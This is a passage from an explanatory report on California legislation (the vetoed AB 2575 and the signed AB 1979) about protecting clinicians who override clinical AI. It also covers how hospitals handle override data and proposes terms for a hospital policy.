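The final text mostly supports Ortega. The coalition wrote on 18 August 2026, before the legislature amended the bill three more times that month. Suppose one nurse examines a patient with heart failure and withholds the fluid that the sepsis software recommends, while another dismisses every sepsis alert without looking at the patient. Both have overridden the software, but under the final text the hospital could discipline the second nurse for failing to assess patients, because the override wouldn't be the only reason. The hospitals were right that they might have to justify such a decision to an official, and some managers might then hesitate to discipline a careless nurse.

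The bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a worker's failure to override was a superseding cause, which would end their own liability. Suppose the first nurse had trusted the software and given the fluid, and the patient's lungs had filled with it. The manufacturer could not have used that argument, but it could still have asked the jury to assign most of the fault to the nurse, and shown that it had given clear warnings. The bar would not have applied to malpractice claims against individual licensed clinicians. It also covered only a failure to override, so a manufacturer could still have argued that a radiologist's rejection of a correct flag was a superseding cause.

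### The veto and AB 1979

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards outside that office's expertise. The message didn't discuss the provision on superseding cause, so his view of it is unknown.

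The bill's final version had partly addressed the objection. The commissioner would not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and the commissioner's decision would not settle a malpractice or licensing case. But if a hospital says it dismissed a nurse for dangerous care and the nurse says the override was the only reason, the commissioner can hardly choose between them without forming some view of the care. A future bill could let the commissioner ask the nursing or medical board for an opinion.

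On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still use independent professional judgment when decision support informs a patient's care. It also forbids them to let AI perform a clinical function on its own, or direct unlicensed staff in performing it, if the law reserves that function for licensed people. Like most Californian laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

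AB 1979 doesn't mention retaliation or override data. The medical boards can act against doctors who violate it, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A nurse who loses shifts after an override could argue that the hospital didn't take reasonable steps, but AB 1979 includes no procedure for the nurse to file a complaint. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labor federation, told Johnson that unions still have work to do on AI in healthcare, so a similar bill may return.

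### Protection that already exists

Existing laws give more protection to clinicians who report problems than to those who only override. California's Health and Safety Code bans health facilities from retaliating against employees and medical staff who complain about the quality of care. If the facility punishes someone within 120 days of the complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the facility proves otherwise. A fault report about an AI tool arguably counts as such a complaint, but clicking Reject probably does not. A nurse who expects trouble over an override is therefore in a stronger position if they also file a report.

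The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 bans employers from punishing someone who in good faith reports information meant for a patient safety organisation, a body that collects and analyses such reports. British whistleblowing law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. A wrong flag from an AI system often breaches no law, so the EU rules may not help a radiologist who reports one.

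No American state appears to have specifically banned retaliation against clinicians who override a clinical AI. States have passed many laws on medical AI, but most address other matters. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) covers rules on topics such as patient consent and bias. Illinois bars AI from making therapy decisions on its own, and Texas requires practitioners to review records that AI has created. Like AB 1979, these two laws keep a professional in charge but do not protect professionals from an employer who wants them to follow the software.

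### Who should see override data

A hospital has to find the clinician who is often wrong without frightening the others into agreement. Much depends on whether the data carry names:

| Form of the data | What the hospital gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Named | It can see who needs help and with which cases | Staff may accept outputs they doubt, to keep their figures normal |
| Coded (a number replaces the name, and one person holds the key) | It can spot an unusual reader and find the name if necessary | Colleagues may guess who is who in a small team, and staff have to trust the key holder |
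| Pooled | It can follow the tool and the whole department with little risk to anyone | A clinician who is often wrong disappears into the average |

Pooling a department's results can hide one reader's high error rate. Suppose ten radiologists each read scans in which the software has correctly flagged 45 bleeds. Nine of them wrongly reject two flags each, and the tenth wrongly rejects nine. The department has wrongly rejected 27 of 450 correct flags, or 6%, compared with 4.4% if the tenth radiologist were like the others. Few committees would react to that difference. Coded data would show that one reader had rejected 20% of the real bleeds the software found.

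Coded or named data can also mislead if the numbers are small. A radiologist who wrongly rejects 5% of correct flags in the long run has nearly a one in five chance of wrongly rejecting four or more out of 45, but only about a one in 3,000 chance of wrongly rejecting nine or more. If the hospital took action at four, it would accuse about two in ten radiologists with this error rate each time it reviewed 45 correct flags per radiologist. The hospital can't get these counts from the override log alone, because it first has to find out which rejected flags were right.

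How the hospital uses override figures matters as much as who can see them. If a high override count can lead directly to discipline, staff will hide their doubts, and the data become less useful for detecting software faults. But if the data can never have consequences, a dangerous clinician may continue for years. A sensible compromise is to let the data start a confidential review but not decide its result. The reviewer reads the scans blind, and the radiologist can explain the cases. Feedback and training come before discipline, which depends on the care itself, for instance whether the radiologist opened all the images before dismissing the flag. A review takes longer than acting on the figures alone, so a hospital with reason to fear immediate harm should restrict the clinician's work during the review.

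Legal privilege can keep some review and reporting records out of court. In most American states, peer-review privilege protects the records of committees that assess a colleague's care. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation. Neither protects the original medical record, so the patient's lawyer can still obtain the chart note and the scan. The same is probably true of the automatic override log, because the software creates it in the ordinary course of care. A committee's later discussion of the log is more likely to be protected.

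Privilege encourages colleagues to criticise each other frankly. But it can also prevent an injured patient from learning that the hospital knew of a pattern, and the hospital may be unable to use a favourable review to defend the radiologist. Disclosure can harm staff, but logs can also help them. In the case of the man who fell, the log shows that the radiologist asked a second reader and deferred the decision. A judge can limit that harm by ordering disclosure of the patient's own case and the tool's error rates, but not of all the radiologist's other overrides.

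Hospitals shouldn't promise staff that override data are confidential without explaining these limits. They also shouldn't delete logs early to protect staff, since missing records can count against them in court.

### Terms for a hospital policy

A hospital can adopt most of the useful parts of both bills without waiting for a law. The numbers below are examples.

1. The clinician caring for the patient may override an output immediately, without a manager's permission. Any second reading that the hospital requires has a time limit.
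2. The hospital does not punish anyone merely for overriding an output or relying on one. Punishment includes worse shifts, poor appraisals and lost training.
3. Staff must still meet the standard of care. The hospital may act against a clinician who fails to assess the patient or invents an override reason.
4. No target, bonus or ranking depends on how often someone agrees with the AI. Productivity targets allow time for careful overrides and fault reports.
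5. The hospital protects anyone who reports a suspected fault in good faith to the hospital, the manufacturer, a regulator or a safety organisation, even if the software turns out to be right.
6. Override data carry a code in place of a name. A safety officer outside the clinician's line of management holds the key, and the hospital does not publish figures for groups of fewer than ten people.
7. The safety officer may identify a clinician only if the figures cross a limit set in advance or a patient has come to serious harm. The officer tells the clinician within five working days.
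8. An independent reader checks the cases before anyone concludes that the clinician was wrong. Any discipline follows the ordinary procedure and rests on the care, never on the number of overrides.
9. Contracts forbid the manufacturer and the platform supplier to identify clinicians from the data or to pass on data about them.
10. The policy tells staff which records a court may obtain and how long the hospital keeps them. Nobody deletes records after a complaint or a claim.
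11. A committee with at least as many front-line staff as managers reviews the policy every three months and tells staff what it has changed.
12. Clinicians who suspect retaliation can complain to someone outside their department, who answers within 20 working days. All these terms also cover temporary staff and radiologists who work for outside companies.
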